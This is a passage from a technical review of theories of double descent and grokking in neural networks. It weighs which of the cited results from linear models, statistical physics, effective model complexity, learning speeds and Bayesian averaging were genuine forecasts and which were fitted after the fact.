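Advani and Saxe then looked for the same pattern in two-layer networks. A "teacher" network with 30 hidden units labelled 300 random inputs, with noise as strong as the signal, and "student" networks of many sizes were trained on these examples. When only the output layer was trainable, the students had up to 16,326 hidden units, and overfitting peaked near 300, one per example. When both layers were trainable, the students had up to 34,430 hidden units, and overfitting peaked at roughly 19, where the network had about 300 parameters in total. In the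 linear model the error at the threshold grows without limit, but in the networks with both layers trained it appeared to level off. The peak was less distinct on real images of the digits 7 and 9, which they attributed mainly to shorter training.

They also derived when a larger student should help. With very noisy labels and long training, a small student did best, with about 60 hidden units when the first layer was frozen. The largest student did best when the labels were nearly clean, even without early stopping.

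Advani and Saxe's work comes closest to a prediction in the early record. Their theory of linear models implied a peak in nonlinear networks, and their experiments found one. The case is weaker because the derivation and the experiments appeared in the same paper, so we can't tell which came first, and because Belkin and colleagues' 2018 paper credits a 1990s study with observing the peak in neural networks earlier. Advani and Saxe tested no nonlinear network with more than two layers. They studied deep networks only in linear form, and expected them to behave like shallow ones. In their examples, test error fell and then rose during training, so they did not anticipate the second descent over training time.

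The physicists Geiger, Spigler and colleagues took a different approach in *The jamming transition as a paradigm to understand the loss landscape* (2018), comparing training to packing grains into a box. At a critical density the grains can no longer avoid overlapping, and the pile suddenly becomes rigid. The network's parameters correspond to the positions of the grains, and an example the network fails to fit corresponds to two overlapping grains. The theory implied a sharp boundary between networks that can fit all their training data and networks that cannot, and one appeared in experiments on deep networks.

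That result concerned only training error. A month later Spigler, Geiger and colleagues (2018), in *A jamming transition from under- to over-parametrization affects generalization in deep learning*, measured test error across the boundary. The error fell, rose to a cusp at the transition, then slowly fell again. Early stopping removed the cusp. They had a forecast of the boundary, but they observed the peak in test error rather than deriving it. Huang and Deng (2026), in *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, still describe the interpolation threshold as a phase transition at which the variance diverges.

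In their work on jamming, Spigler and colleagues also corrected the linear theory's threshold, which in least squares is exactly one parameter per example. They found that the threshold in deep networks can differ from this and depends on the structure of the data. For ReLU networks, they argued that it is at most about four parameters per example. This limit is partly fitted, because it uses a constant measured in trained networks.

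When Hastie and colleagues published in March 2019, the name and the curve were already public, and they describe their work as recovering phenomena that others had observed. Their derivation of the peak is still a clear case of independent derivation, because nothing in least squares was adjusted to produce it. To get low error from very large models, however, they chose kinds of data on which large models would perform best, and they say that such cases are easy to construct. Their theorems prove that this known behaviour is possible in a linear model, but give little reason to have expected it in advance.

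Mei and Montanari tried to remove that weakness. They objected to plain linear regression because it favours small models unless one adds an ad hoc gap between the model and the truth, and because it ties the number of parameters to the number of inputs. So they analysed a two-layer network with a frozen random first layer, in which one can add hidden units without changing the data. They derived an exact formula for the test error in the limit of many inputs, examples and hidden units, and it agreed closely with simulations.

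The formula gives an error curve with the peak, and error is lowest in networks with far more parameters than examples if the signal is strong enough relative to the noise. The bias also peaks at the threshold, so double descent occurs even without label noise. But Belkin and colleagues had already measured double descent in networks of this kind, so the derivation, though independent, reproduced a known curve.

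The derivation from linear models also does not show that ordinary deep networks behave the same way. Hastie and colleagues point out that their linear model corresponds to a neural network only in the lazy regime, where the weights barely move, and that learning the features could change the behaviour significantly.

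## What linear theory predicted next: extra peaks and vanishing peaks

Most of the linear derivations appeared after double descent had a name, so they could only account for a curve that people had already seen. But the same formulas describe curves that nobody had plotted. In 2020 several groups predicted the shapes of some of these curves, and most of the groups trained networks to check.

### Two peaks on one curve

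Least squares has one weight per input, so its error peaks when the number of training examples, n, reaches the number of inputs, d. A neural network can have far more parameters than inputs, and its peak comes when n is close to the number of parameters, p. d'Ascoli, Sagun and Biroli (2020), in *Triple descent and the Two Kinds of Overfitting*, noticed that researchers often treated these as the same peak, and showed that a single model can have both. They called this triple descent, but acknowledged that the error usually doesn't fall before the first peak, so it descends only twice.

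They worked with the random-features model that Mei and Montanari had solved. Each frozen unit takes a random combination of the inputs and passes it through an activation function, which is a fixed curve such as the ReLU. In very large models, the table Z of unit outputs behaves like a sum of two terms:

$$Z \approx \sqrt{\zeta}\,\frac{X\Theta^\top}{\sqrt{d}} + \sqrt{\eta-\zeta}\;W.$$

Here X holds the inputs, Θ holds the frozen weights and W is random noise. The constants ζ and η depend only on the activation function, and their ratio r = ζ/η measures how close that function is to a straight line. The ratio is 0 for the absolute value, 0.5 for the ReLU, about 0.92 for tanh (an S-shaped curve) and 1 for a straight line.

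The linear term has only d independent directions, however many units there are, so its small singular values appear at n = d, as in least squares. The noise term has p, so its small singular values appear at n = p. At n = d the noise term also raises the small singular values of the linear term, which makes the peak there smaller. In one sweep with ten units per input, that peak stood out only when the labels were very noisy and r was above about 0.8.

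The formulas imply several other differences between the peaks:

| | Peak at n = d | Peak at n = p |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the error | label noise | label noise and the random frozen weights |
| Clean labels | vanishes | survives |
| Straighter activation function | grows | shrinks |
| Stronger penalty on weights, or averaging ten models | barely changes | shrinks |
| Time in training | forms early | forms late |

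The last row follows from Advani and Saxe's result that directions with small singular values take longest to learn. The peak at n = p comes from singular values close to zero, and the other peak comes from larger ones.

d'Ascoli and colleagues then trained ordinary networks with three layers of weights and 196 inputs. The labels came from a random teacher network, with heavy noise added. Both peaks appeared, and the networks also agreed with the last three rows of the table. Mei and Montanari's formula had no constants that anyone could have tuned to produce a second peak, so this is good evidence for the theory. It may even be a forecast, but the derivation and the experiments came out together, so it's impossible to be sure.

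When d'Ascoli and colleagues replaced the random inputs with handwritten digits, the random-features model still had both peaks in the predicted places. But networks trained on CIFAR-10 had no clean peak at n = d. Instead, they overfitted across a broad range of smaller sample sizes, and tanh networks had two peaks, at about 3% and 1% of d. The peak predicted at n = p came at a sample size that grew more slowly than p.

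d'Ascoli and colleagues put the extra peaks down to the uneven variance of real images. There was a precedent for this in linear regression. Nakkiran, Venkat and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Regularization Can Mitigate Double Descent*, simulated 30 inputs, half of them with ten times the variance of the rest, and got one peak at around 15 examples and another at 30. So the explanation is plausible, but it only says that the peaks on CIFAR-10 should lie somewhere at or below d. I would call it a fit after the fact.

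Advani and Saxe had worked out how the test error of a linear model changes during training, but their examples had no second descent. *Model, sample, and epoch-wise descents* (Bodin and Macris, 2021) did the same for the random-features model, using assumptions that were checked by simulation rather than proved. The spikes in test error develop only after a definite time, and the error dips before they do, so stopping early can help. For some settings, the error also falls, rises in a long bump and falls again within a single run. The 2019 experiments on deep networks had already shown such a bump, so this result is an independent derivation rather than a prediction.

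### A peak far past the threshold

In *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions*, Adlam and Pennington (2020) looked for another peak in much larger models. They studied the neural tangent kernel, which describes the linear model that a very wide network becomes in the lazy regime. That model has one feature for each weight in the network.

A network with d inputs and one hidden layer of h units has dh weights in the first layer and h in the second. Either layer's features could fit n examples by themselves once they number about n, which happens at h = n/d for the first layer and h = n for the second. With 1,000 examples and 100 inputs, these widths are 10 and 1,000, which give about 1,000 and 101,000 parameters in total. If d grows in proportion to n, the larger parameter count grows as n².

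This counting argument only suggests where an extra peak might occur. Adlam and Pennington derived an exact formula for the test error around the larger size and found that the error can rise and fall again there, even though the network already has far more parameters than it needs to fit its data. They traced the effect to the second-layer weights. They also reported that the extra peak can appear in finite networks trained by gradient descent.

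The experiment matters more than usual here because the formula alone couldn't establish that real networks would have the extra peak. As Adlam and Pennington acknowledge, the kernel is a reliable guide to a trained network only when the width is much larger than the number of examples, and the extra peak occurs where the two are about equal. This is one of the better candidates for a forecast in the double-descent literature, since the theory pointed to a region where no peak was known. But the forecast is only that the peak *can* occur, so finding many networks without one wouldn't refute it.

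### As many peaks as you like

Chen, Min and colleagues (2020), in *Multiple Descent*, proved that plain linear regression can produce an error curve with any number of peaks. An earlier result had shown that an upper bound on the error has several peaks, but this doesn't mean the error itself does.

They fix the number of examples and reveal the features one at a time. Past the threshold, they can make the error fall at the next step by drawing the new feature from a standard normal distribution, or rise by drawing it from a mixture of three narrow clumps, one at zero and one on either side. This lets them choose where each peak occurs.

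Below the threshold, adding a feature never lowers the error, whatever distribution they choose, because their model is correctly specified and extra features bring only more noise. But they can make the error rise as steeply as they like. Suppose a new feature's values all land in the clump at zero for the training examples. The training data then barely constrain the feature's weight, so the fit may make it enormous, which ruins the prediction for a test example from one of the other clumps.

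I think linear theory makes testable predictions even though it allows almost any curve, so Popper's complaint about untestable theories doesn't apply. Newton's laws likewise allow a thrown ball to land almost anywhere, but they give a single landing point once somebody has measured its speed and direction. Given the distribution of the features, the true weights, the noise and the number of examples, linear theory gives a single curve. Chen and colleagues' control over the curve also doesn't extend to the interpolation threshold, where Holzmüller's lower bound shows that the error from noise must rise for almost any features.

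Their construction does undermine the idea that least squares has a natural curve with exactly one peak. Predicting a single peak for a real dataset also requires an assumption about its features. Chen and colleagues remark that complicated curves rarely occur in practice unless someone constructs them, and that the way typical data interact with learning algorithms is "far from being understood". So linear theory can predict the curve for a given set of features, but it can't explain why most datasets give such simple curves.

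### Peaks that disappear with tuning

Ridge regression adds a penalty of λ times the sum of the squared weights to the training error, where λ is a constant. Nakkiran and colleagues proved that the best possible λ removes the peak for correctly specified linear regression with independent standard normal inputs. With that λ, adding a training example never raises the expected test error, whatever the true weights, the noise level or the number of inputs.

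The proof is short. With noise variance s² and true weights β, the best penalty is ds²/‖β‖² at every sample size. (With 500 inputs, noise variance 0.25 and true weights of length 1, it is 125.) The expected error, including the noise in the test label, is then

$$s^2 + \mathbb{E}\sum_{i=1}^{d} \frac{s^2}{\sigma_i^2 + d s^2/\|\beta\|^2},$$

where the σ's are the singular values of the training inputs, with zeros for directions that the data miss. Adding an example can't make any singular value smaller, so no term in the sum can grow. A direction that the data miss completely costs ‖β‖²/d, and a faint glimpse of it lowers the cost slightly. Without the penalty, a faint glimpse is exactly what makes the error explode.

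They proved a matching result for model size. In this setup, the model is fitted to a random projection of the inputs, larger models use more of that projection, and the best penalty changes with model size.

Tuning λ does not always stop the error from rising as examples are added. In their counterexample, 98% of examples have one input, with a label of exactly 1, and the other 2% have a second input, with a label of either 20 or −20 at random. The same λ applies to both the clean input and the noisy one. Even with the best λ for each sample size, the expected error rises from just under 8.16 with one example to just over 8.17 with two. The increase is tiny and the problem is contrived, but it shows that the theorem can fail without its assumptions. For normal inputs with unequal variances, they could only conjecture that the error never rises when λ is tuned.

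They then tested models that the theorem doesn't cover. With the best penalty, random-features classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small clothing images, had no peak in test error as either the sample or the model grew. The harder test used five-layer convolutional networks on CIFAR-100, which show double descent even with clean labels. After a million training steps, networks with little or no weight decay still had the peak, but with the best weight decay for each size, the test error was "largely monotonic". The best weight decay varied with the network's width.

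The theorem doesn't cover convolutional networks, so applying it to them was an extension by analogy, and it mostly held. If tuning weight decay properly removes the peak, then the peak is partly a sign of poor tuning, which may be why practitioners seldom see it.

D'Ascoli and colleagues found that regularisation hardly affects the peak at n = d. This appears to conflict with Nakkiran and colleagues' simulation with 30 inputs, where tuned ridge removed two peaks, both of the kind that d'Ascoli and colleagues call linear. Two differences probably explain the conflict. The nonlinear models already had some built-in regularisation from the noise term, so adding a little more made less difference. D'Ascoli and colleagues also compared a few fixed penalties, whereas the theorem is about the best penalty, which can be very large when the labels are mostly noise.

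Discarding the weak directions before fitting can also remove the peak. Principal component regression finds the directions in which the training inputs vary most and fits a linear model to those alone. In *No Double Descent in Principal Component Regression*, Gedon, Ribeiro and Schön (2024) studied inputs with a few strong directions on top of uniform background variation, and found no peak at the threshold in either their analysis or their simulations. Huang, Hogg and Villar also show that for some kinds of data the method avoids the unlimited error of least squares.

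This is consistent with Schaeffer and colleagues' experiments, where cutting off the small singular values also removed the peak. But the peak disappears only if one keeps few enough directions. If the directions come from the true distribution of the inputs instead of the training sample, one can keep more directions than there are examples, and double descent returns.

### Alloys, differential equations and ocean temperatures

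If the features determine where the peaks fall, we should be able to locate the peaks without the labels. Transtrum, Hart and colleagues showed how in *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition* (2024; published in *Physical Review Research* in 2025). In engineering, aliasing occurs when a fast vibration, sampled too rarely, looks like a slow one. This is why wagon wheels in old films seem to turn backwards. Something similar happens in any linear fit, because the parts of the true function that the model leaves out can look, at the training points, like combinations of the parts it includes.

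Their main theorem describes how the smallest nonzero singular value changes when the model gains a feature. If, on the training inputs, the new feature is independent of the existing ones, the value stays the same or falls, and if it is a combination of them, the value stays the same or rises. Aliasing therefore tends to build up while new features are independent and to drop once they are combinations of earlier ones. Random features are nearly always independent until there are n of them, which gives the usual single peak.

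They tried this on a standard problem in materials science, predicting the energy of platinum–copper alloys from the arrangement of the atoms. They trained on 600 of 2,346 arrangements, using features that describe pairs of atoms, triplets and larger groups. When the features were added in random order, the error showed ordinary double descent, with a peak at 600 features. When they were added in the order that specialists prefer, with pairs before triplets and compact groups before spread-out ones, the error had several peaks and valleys, like the curves Chen and colleagues had built by hand, and nothing special happened at 600. The peaks occurred where new features stopped being independent.

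Transtrum and colleagues start by presenting the alloy curve as a puzzle, so I wouldn't call their account of it a forecast. It is still a strong independent derivation, because they located the peaks without using the energies.

They also tested this explanation by changing the cause, small singular values. They solved a simple differential equation by fitting sine waves at 32 evenly spaced points. Sine waves are perpendicular to one another on evenly spaced points, so no small singular values arise. There was no peak, and the error was lowest exactly at the interpolation threshold, where least squares is supposed to do worst. When they shifted the points slightly at random, the peak appeared and the best model moved below the threshold. The same reasoning explains why engineers can safely use the discrete Fourier transform, which has exactly as many coefficients as data points.

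The aliasing theorem gives the places where peaks can occur. The formula that Klishin and colleagues used for sea-surface temperatures also gives the peaks' height and explains why some came early. When they placed sensors at random, the 24th landed where the 100 temperature patterns barely register, and that one sensor raised the error to about ten times the normal variation in the data. By 100 sensors, the error was over a hundred times the normal variation. With carefully chosen sites, the peak didn't come until about 100 sensors and reached only about ten times the normal variation.

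Simulations of waves were a better test because benchmarks had already shown the spike near 100. To save time, engineers often compute the hardest term of an equation at only a few points and reconstruct the rest from a small set of patterns. They commonly use as many points as patterns, which is the worst choice according to the theory. Klishin and colleagues simulated the nonlinear Schrödinger equation, a standard model of waves, this way. Some runs diverged, but only when the number of points was close to the number of patterns.

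Both groups found double descent where the theory predicted it, although each published its theory and tests together. For the waves, the remedy is to use more points than patterns, or to regularise. For a single temperature map without regularisation, Klishin and colleagues suggest that about 80 well-placed sensors do better than 100 when there are 100 patterns.

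## Explanations of double descent in deep networks

The linear theory assumes that a model's features are fixed before training, but a deep network learns its features during training. The network's interpolation threshold also depends on both its size and how long it trains, since a network that can't fit its training set after ten epochs may fit it perfectly after a thousand. Most explanations of double descent in deep networks therefore have to include the training process.

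### Effective model complexity

Nakkiran and colleagues measured complexity by counting examples instead of parameters. Their effective model complexity (EMC) describes a complete training procedure T, which covers the architecture, the optimiser and the number of training steps:

$$\mathrm{EMC}_{D,\varepsilon}(T) = \max\{\, n : \mathbb{E}_{S \sim D^n}[\mathrm{Error}_S(T(S))] \le \varepsilon \,\}.$$

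The effective model complexity (EMC) of a training procedure is the largest number of labelled examples it can fit with an average training error of no more than a small number ε, where the average is over training sets drawn from the data distribution. For a linear model with d random features, the EMC is d, which reproduces the familiar peak in test error at one feature per example. In a deep network, longer training raises the EMC, and label noise lowers it because random labels are harder to fit.

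The hypothesis is that when the EMC is far below or far above n, any change to the training procedure that raises the EMC will lower the test error. When the EMC is about equal to n, such a change may raise or lower the test error.

Effective model complexity (EMC) can explain why label noise moves the peak. The VC dimension, an older measure of complexity, can't, because it depends on what a family of models could fit under some labelling. When Nakkiran and colleagues changed the label noise, the number of examples or the data augmentation (training on shifted and mirrored copies of the photographs), the peak moved with the interpolation threshold. The experiments could have shown the peak moving separately from the threshold, so they support the link between the two.

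But the hypothesis is imprecise. Nakkiran and colleagues chose ε = 0.1 by rule of thumb and didn't formally define how far EMC must be from n for the predictions to apply. They also couldn't say how wide the critical interval around n is, except that it varies with the data and the training procedure. The hypothesis allows test error to rise or fall inside this interval, so a defender could explain away almost any awkward result by placing it there. EMC also doesn't explain why the error peaks. Nakkiran and colleagues offered an intuition from linear models, that a network at the threshold has effectively only one way to fit its training data, but they left the mechanism in deep networks as an open question.

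The paper is ambiguous about whether the researchers used EMC to predict double descent over training time, but they appear to have applied it after the fact. One passage credits EMC with "novel insights like epoch-wise double descent and sample non-monotonicity", which suggests a prediction. The abstract, however, presents EMC as a way to unify the phenomena, and the acknowledgements trace the training-time work to a colleague's suggestion for a plot. Only the acknowledgements describe the order of events, and they suggest that the group saw the training-time curve before explaining it with EMC. Some of the same researchers had already linked longer training to greater complexity in an earlier 2019 paper, so they may have half expected the curve, but they recorded no prediction.

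These explanations have a better claim to having predicted the sample-size version, in which more data can hurt performance. This happens because extra data moves the peak towards larger models. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* calls the effect a consequence of double descent. The argument derives the effect independently, but it appeared together with the experiments on transformers, and the effect was already known in linear classifiers.

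### Is the second descent an artefact of the axis?

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar argued in *A U-turn on Double Descent* (2023) that the second descent comes from counting parameters along more than one axis. The clearest case is the random forest experiment of Belkin and colleagues, which first adds leaves to a tree and then adds more trees. The switch is less obvious in linear regression, where each new feature gives the fit another direction to use until the number of features reaches n, the number of training examples. After that, the fit still uses only n directions, and adding features changes which ones.

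This objection is harder to apply to deep networks. Nakkiran and colleagues varied a single setting, the width, and trained all the layers at every width. When double descent occurs over training time, the number of parameters doesn't change.

Still, changing one setting can change two properties of a network. *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens* (2024) extended the argument to networks trained on CIFAR-10. It measured "effective parameters" by how strongly each prediction depends on the individual training labels. A prediction that copies one of the n labels counts as n effective parameters, and one that averages k labels equally counts as n/k. The count can be high on the training inputs and low on new ones. The experiments suggest that bigger networks do not necessarily compute more complex functions on new inputs, which would reconcile double descent with the classical U-shaped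 curve of test error.

In a linear model, the error from noise equals the noise variance times this count, divided by n. So if the count peaks where the test error peaks, the two peaks are partly the same fact in different units. The count is useful for describing double descent, but as an explanation it was fitted afterwards.

*Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (2020) instead used effective dimensionality, which is roughly the number of directions in weight space that the training data determine. Among networks with almost no training loss, those with lower effective dimensionality did better on test data. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* similarly argues that larger models in the second descent fit the data equally well but can be more compressible. Effective dimensionality is calculated from training data alone, which is encouraging, but the mock prime-number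 theory didn't use test labels either. Showing that low effective dimensionality causes the second descent would require changing it separately from the network's other properties.

### Learning at different speeds

Heckel and Yilmaz (2020), in *Early Stopping in Deep Networks*, rejected EMC as an explanation of the training-time curve. They argued that a network learns several things at different speeds, each with its own U-shaped error curve, and that adding these curves together produces the second descent.

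They started with linear regression. If feature i contributes aᵢ to the variance of the true signal, its contribution to the test error after t steps is approximately

$$U_i(t) = a_i(1-r_i)^{2t} + \frac{s^2}{n}\left(1-(1-r_i)^t\right)^2,$$

where s² is the noise variance and rᵢ is the step size times the variance of the feature. The first term shrinks as the model learns the feature, and the second grows as it fits noise.

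In their two-feature example, each feature contributes 2.25 to the initial error, but r is 0.05 for the first and about 0.0011 for the second. If s²/n is 2, the combined error starts at 4.5 and falls to 3.23 by step 16 as the model learns the first feature. Noise then pushes it up to 3.83 around step 75. By about step 670, the model has learned enough of the second feature to bring the error down to 3.06, after which it climbs slowly towards 4. If a larger step size for the second feature made both features' error curves reach their minimums at the same step, the combined error would fall to 2.12.

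The formula holds when examples far outnumber features, so the model never gets close to fitting its noisy labels. In one simulation, Heckel and Yilmaz used 700 features and 4,200 examples. The EMC of such a model would be well below the threshold, where longer training should only help. The result shows that a second descent over training time doesn't require crossing the threshold, but it doesn't refute the hypothesis, which formally covers only neural networks.

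The proof for two-layer networks gives only an upper bound on the error, and it applies only to extremely wide networks in the lazy regime. The bound is a sum of U-shaped curves, so it can rise and fall more than once, but the error need not follow the same pattern.

### Removing the second descent

If mismatched speeds cause the second descent, matching them should remove it. Heckel and Yilmaz tested this on a five-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10 with 20% label noise. Their analysis of the untrained network indicated that the last layer would learn much faster than the convolutional layers. When they gave the last layer a smaller step size, the second descent disappeared and the minimum test error was lower than before. Reducing the step size in the later half of a ResNet-18 also removed it.

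This is the closest any of these accounts comes to a forecast, because nobody had reported that layer step sizes control the double descent curve. The evidence is stronger for the convolutional network, where Heckel and Yilmaz used a measurement to identify which layer to slow down. They reported no such measurement for the ResNet-18, so they may have found the right layers by trial and error. They also had no theorem for either network, and they published the idea together with the tests.

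A defender of EMC could reply that a smaller step size changes the training procedure, and that the hypothesis never promised a peak in every procedure. That reply saves the hypothesis by giving up much of its content. Heckel and Yilmaz found another difference between training time and model size when they measured variance, the part of the error that comes from the model's sensitivity to its particular training set. In theories of model size, variance rises to a peak and then falls. In their convolutional network it kept rising throughout training. (One passage of their appendix has bias and variance the other way round, but the main text and the figure caption agree.)

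Pezeshki, Mitra and colleagues (2021), in *Multi-scale Feature Learning Dynamics*, reached a similar explanation through statistical physics. A linear "student" learns from a noisy linear "teacher", but sees some features much more strongly than others. They reduced the student's test error, up to a constant scale, to

$$\tfrac{1}{2}(1+Q-2R),$$

where R measures how well the student's weights line up with the teacher's and Q measures the size of the student's weights as they act on the inputs. Both start at zero, which gives an error of a half, and a perfect student has both equal to one. While the student overfits the strong features, Q grows faster than the improvement in R can offset. The weak features later raise R enough to bring the error down again.

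The theory also covers weight decay, because stopping after t steps with step size η acts much like adding a penalty of 1/(ηt). Strong weight decay should prevent overfitting, a moderate amount should produce a U-shaped error curve, and a small amount should allow the second descent. Pezeshki and colleagues found the same three patterns in a ResNet-18 with 15% label noise, averaged over 50 runs. The match is qualitative, because they compared squared error in the linear model with classification error in the network, and they used a feature-strength ratio of 100 in the linear model without measuring the ratio in the network. They derived the linear result independently, but the curve was already known.

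Stephenson and Lee (2021) provided a sharper test in *When and how epochwise double descent happens*. They built a linear model in which noise affects only the directions that the model learns quickly. They chose this setup to produce a second descent, so getting one is not evidence for the theory. But the model also implied two noise thresholds. Below the lower threshold, the test error never rises and then falls again. Above the higher one, it does, but the second descent doesn't go below the minimum error of the first, so stopping early is still best.

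They then trained ResNet18s on CIFAR-10 with up to 10% random labels, using ten random seeds per setting. In the wider networks, the second descent appeared at about 2.5% noise, and at higher noise levels it no longer reached a lower error than the first. Nakkiran and colleagues had already found no second descent over training time on clean CIFAR-10, so only the more detailed dependence on noise and width was new. The 2.5% figure didn't come from the linear model. Still, the result conflicts with Nakkiran and colleagues' inference from EMC that early stopping helps only networks near the threshold.

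Stephenson and Lee also removed the second descent in two ways. Taking slow-to-learn features out of the images made the network worse, as expected if those features carry useful information. Changing the training dynamics removed the second descent without this harm. These results and the step-size experiments make different learning speeds the best-supported explanation of the training-time curve.

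### How a network can fit wrong labels and still improve

Learning speeds explain when the error falls again, but not how a network can fit thousands of wrong labels and still do well on new photographs. Kubo, Uda and Iida (2026) raised this objection in *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* and examined the internals of networks for an answer.

In an experiment with three fully connected networks trained on CIFAR-10, each training photograph had a 30% chance of having a wrong label. Only the largest network, with seven layers, showed a second descent. For its first 100 epochs it learned only the correctly labelled photographs. From then until about epoch 7,000 it learned the wrong labels too, and the test loss rose. The test loss then began to fall, even though the network went on fitting the wrong labels slightly better.

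In this network, correctly and wrongly labelled photographs of frogs at first produced similar activity, which then diverged, especially in the deeper layers. Around the start of the second descent, one neuron in the second hidden layer became far more active than its neighbours, regardless of the photograph's class. Kubo and colleagues propose that this neuron helps compress the real patterns into a small part of the network, leaving the rest free to memorise the wrong labels.

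The smaller networks make this scenario less convincing. All three networks eventually fitted both kinds of label about equally well, and the five-layer network separated the two kinds of frog about as clearly as the largest one did. The five-layer and three-layer networks also developed highly active neurons, but only near the end of a million epochs, which may have been too late to affect the test loss. Kubo and colleagues based the scenario on these measurements, so it was fitted after the fact. An obvious test would be to switch off the unusually active neuron and see whether the test loss rises again.

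### The threshold as a phase transition

Li and Goldenfeld (2026), in *Broken Ergodicity and the Violation of the Fluctuation–Dissipation Theorem Lead to Generalization*, returned to linear regression but followed the whole course of training. They used dynamical mean-field theory, a method from physics that replaces thousands of interacting weights with one typical weight under an average force and random noise. With α as the number of features per example, and without regularisation, the final test error is

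$$\frac{s^2}{1-\alpha} \quad (\alpha<1), \qquad \frac{\alpha-1}{\alpha}\,C_0 + \frac{s^2\alpha}{\alpha-1} \quad (\alpha>1).$$

Here C₀ combines the size of the true weights with the spread of the starting weights. If the starting weights are zero, these are the linear theory's least-squares formulas in the limit of large models and datasets, including the noise in the test label.

Li and Goldenfeld's new results concern the training dynamics. Training eventually erases the effect of the starting weights below the threshold, but above it a fraction (α − 1)/α of any initial disturbance remains permanently. With twice as many features as examples, half of it remains. This happens because training can move the weights only along directions that the training inputs span. The fluctuation–dissipation theorem, which links a system's random jitter in equilibrium to its response to a push, also no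 longer holds above the threshold. Li and Goldenfeld compare the change to the onset of superconductivity.

They argue that this lasting memory explains why networks with more parameters than examples generalise. That is hard to accept because, in their own formula, the memory term *adds* to the error and the improvement past the threshold comes from the noise term. Simulations with 1,000 examples matched the formulas closely, so this is a sound independent derivation for linear regression. The calculation doesn't cover deep networks, so it doesn't yet imply anything specific about them.

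### Averaging over many networks

Ordinary training ends with one set of weights. A Bayesian predictor averages the predictions of every possible set of weights, giving more influence to sets that fit the data and are plausible under a prior (an initial assumption about the weights). Sets that fit the noise in different ways make different mistakes on new inputs, so averaging should shrink the peak.

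According to *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, Wilson and Izmailov found in 2020 that Bayesian model averaging can remove the double descent peak altogether if the average covers several distinct regions of good weights. Nakkiran and colleagues had already found that averaging separately trained networks helps a lot near the interpolation threshold. The Bayesian argument is therefore an independent derivation of a known benefit, and the newer finding is that the peak can disappear completely.

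Cheng and Spiegel (2026), in *Understanding Double Descent through Universal Compression*, asked which part of the test loss the averaging removes. Their starting point is that a model which gives the right answers high probability can also encode them in few bits. They proved that the excess test loss, meaning the loss beyond what randomness in the data makes unavoidable, is at most the sum of four terms:

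- *Approximation and shift* is the change in the trained network's excess loss when one replaces data from the closest available network with the real data.
- *Batch regret* is the worst-case loss that even the best possible predictor suffers because it doesn't know the true weights.
- *Prior cost* is the extra worst-case loss from using a particular prior.
- *The gap* is the largest amount, over all possible true weights, by which the trained network does worse than the Bayesian average.

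Batch regret can't fall as networks get larger, because a larger family includes all the hard cases of the smaller one. It therefore can't produce the second descent, as Cheng and Spiegel suspected.

They trained five-layer convolutional networks of different widths on the 50,000 training photographs in CIFAR-10. At each width they ran ordinary training eight times. To approximate the Bayesian average, they also ran eight chains of a method that adds carefully scaled noise to each step, so that the weights keep moving among plausible values. They then averaged the predictions from ten points in each chain. With 20% label noise, test loss peaked sharply for the ordinary networks but had no pronounced peak for the Bayesian average.

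Approximation and shift could still have caused some of that peak, so they repeated the experiment with entirely random labels. The best possible prediction is then 10% for every class. A network can produce this exactly if its final layer is all zeros, so the approximation-and-shift term is zero. At width 14, the ordinary networks had an average test loss of 8.659 nats, equivalent to giving the correct label a probability of about 1 in 5,800. The Bayesian average had a loss of 2.303 nats, the same as giving each of the ten classes equal probability.

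Given Cheng and Spiegel's result, the gap probably causes much of the peak, but random labels are an unusually easy test for the Bayesian average, because a predictor that learns nothing from them gets a perfect score. Besides the averaging, the chains differ from ordinary training in their prior and added noise. A separate experiment with slightly different networks suggests these differences matter. With 20% label noise, averaging 32 or more ordinary networks removed the peak in classification error. With random labels, averaging 16 shrank the peak in test loss but did not remove it.

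The four-term bound doesn't predict a peak either. Cheng and Spiegel calculated the gap exactly only in a toy model with 64 data points, where the gap peaked while batch regret kept rising. For the convolutional networks, they did not estimate batch regret, prior cost or the worst-case gap, and they had no formula for how the gap changes with width. Their explanation of where the peak occurs was therefore fitted afterwards, although the experiments show that the peak depends heavily on how one turns the training data into predictions.

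## Grokking as random search, loss spikes, falling complexity or rounding error

By the time a network groks, it has been getting its training examples right for thousands of steps. Its weights must still be changing, and different theories attributed the change to random noise in the updates, sudden spikes in the training loss, a slow fall in the network's complexity, or rounding errors in the computer's arithmetic.

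### A random walk among perfect fits

Beren Millidge proposed the noise theory in the blog post *Grokking Grokking* (2022), published in the same month as the full grokking paper. A network with far more weights than it needs has a huge number of settings with zero training loss, which Millidge pictures as one connected surface. Training reaches this surface at a more or less random point, usually one that generalises badly. The loss then stops pushing the weights in any particular direction, but each update uses a random batch of examples, and the resulting noise makes the weights wander until they reach a region that generalises.

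Millidge called these ideas mostly speculative and reported no experiments, but they have some testable implications:

- A network with too few spare weights has only scattered islands of zero loss. It should get stuck on one and never grok.
- Weight decay should help if the solutions that generalise have small weights, because it leaves less of the surface to search. (Power and colleagues had already reported that it helps.)
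- Methods that explore faster than a random walk, such as Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, should shorten the delay.

The post did not explain why the walk should end in a region that generalises, or stay there. Millidge acknowledged this in *Addendum to Grokking Grokking* (2023) and offered two answers. Noise pushes the weights further off the surface where the surface curves sharply, so on average they drift towards flatter regions. Flat regions also take up much more of the surface. If flat solutions generalise better, both effects favour grokking, and the second should make it more reliable in larger networks. Kozyrev (2024), in *How to explain grokking*, also modelled training as Brownian motion, using ideas from thermodynamics.

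One difficulty is that networks can grok without batch noise. Notsawo and colleagues used the entire training set for every update, and one of their networks fitted half of a modular addition table in under 300 steps and generalised at about 7,000. Weight decay can move the weights without noise. In *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025) showed that under a small weight decay λ, an idealised network first settles on a surface of solutions and then, after a time of order 1/λ, drifts slowly and deterministically along it.

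The best evidence against random search comes from a task that seems to require it. In *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022) trained networks on sparse parity. Each input is a string of, say, 50 random signs, and the label is the product of three particular signs. There are 19,600 possible triplets. A guess with two of the three positions right predicts the label no better than a coin toss, so partly correct guesses don't help narrow the search.

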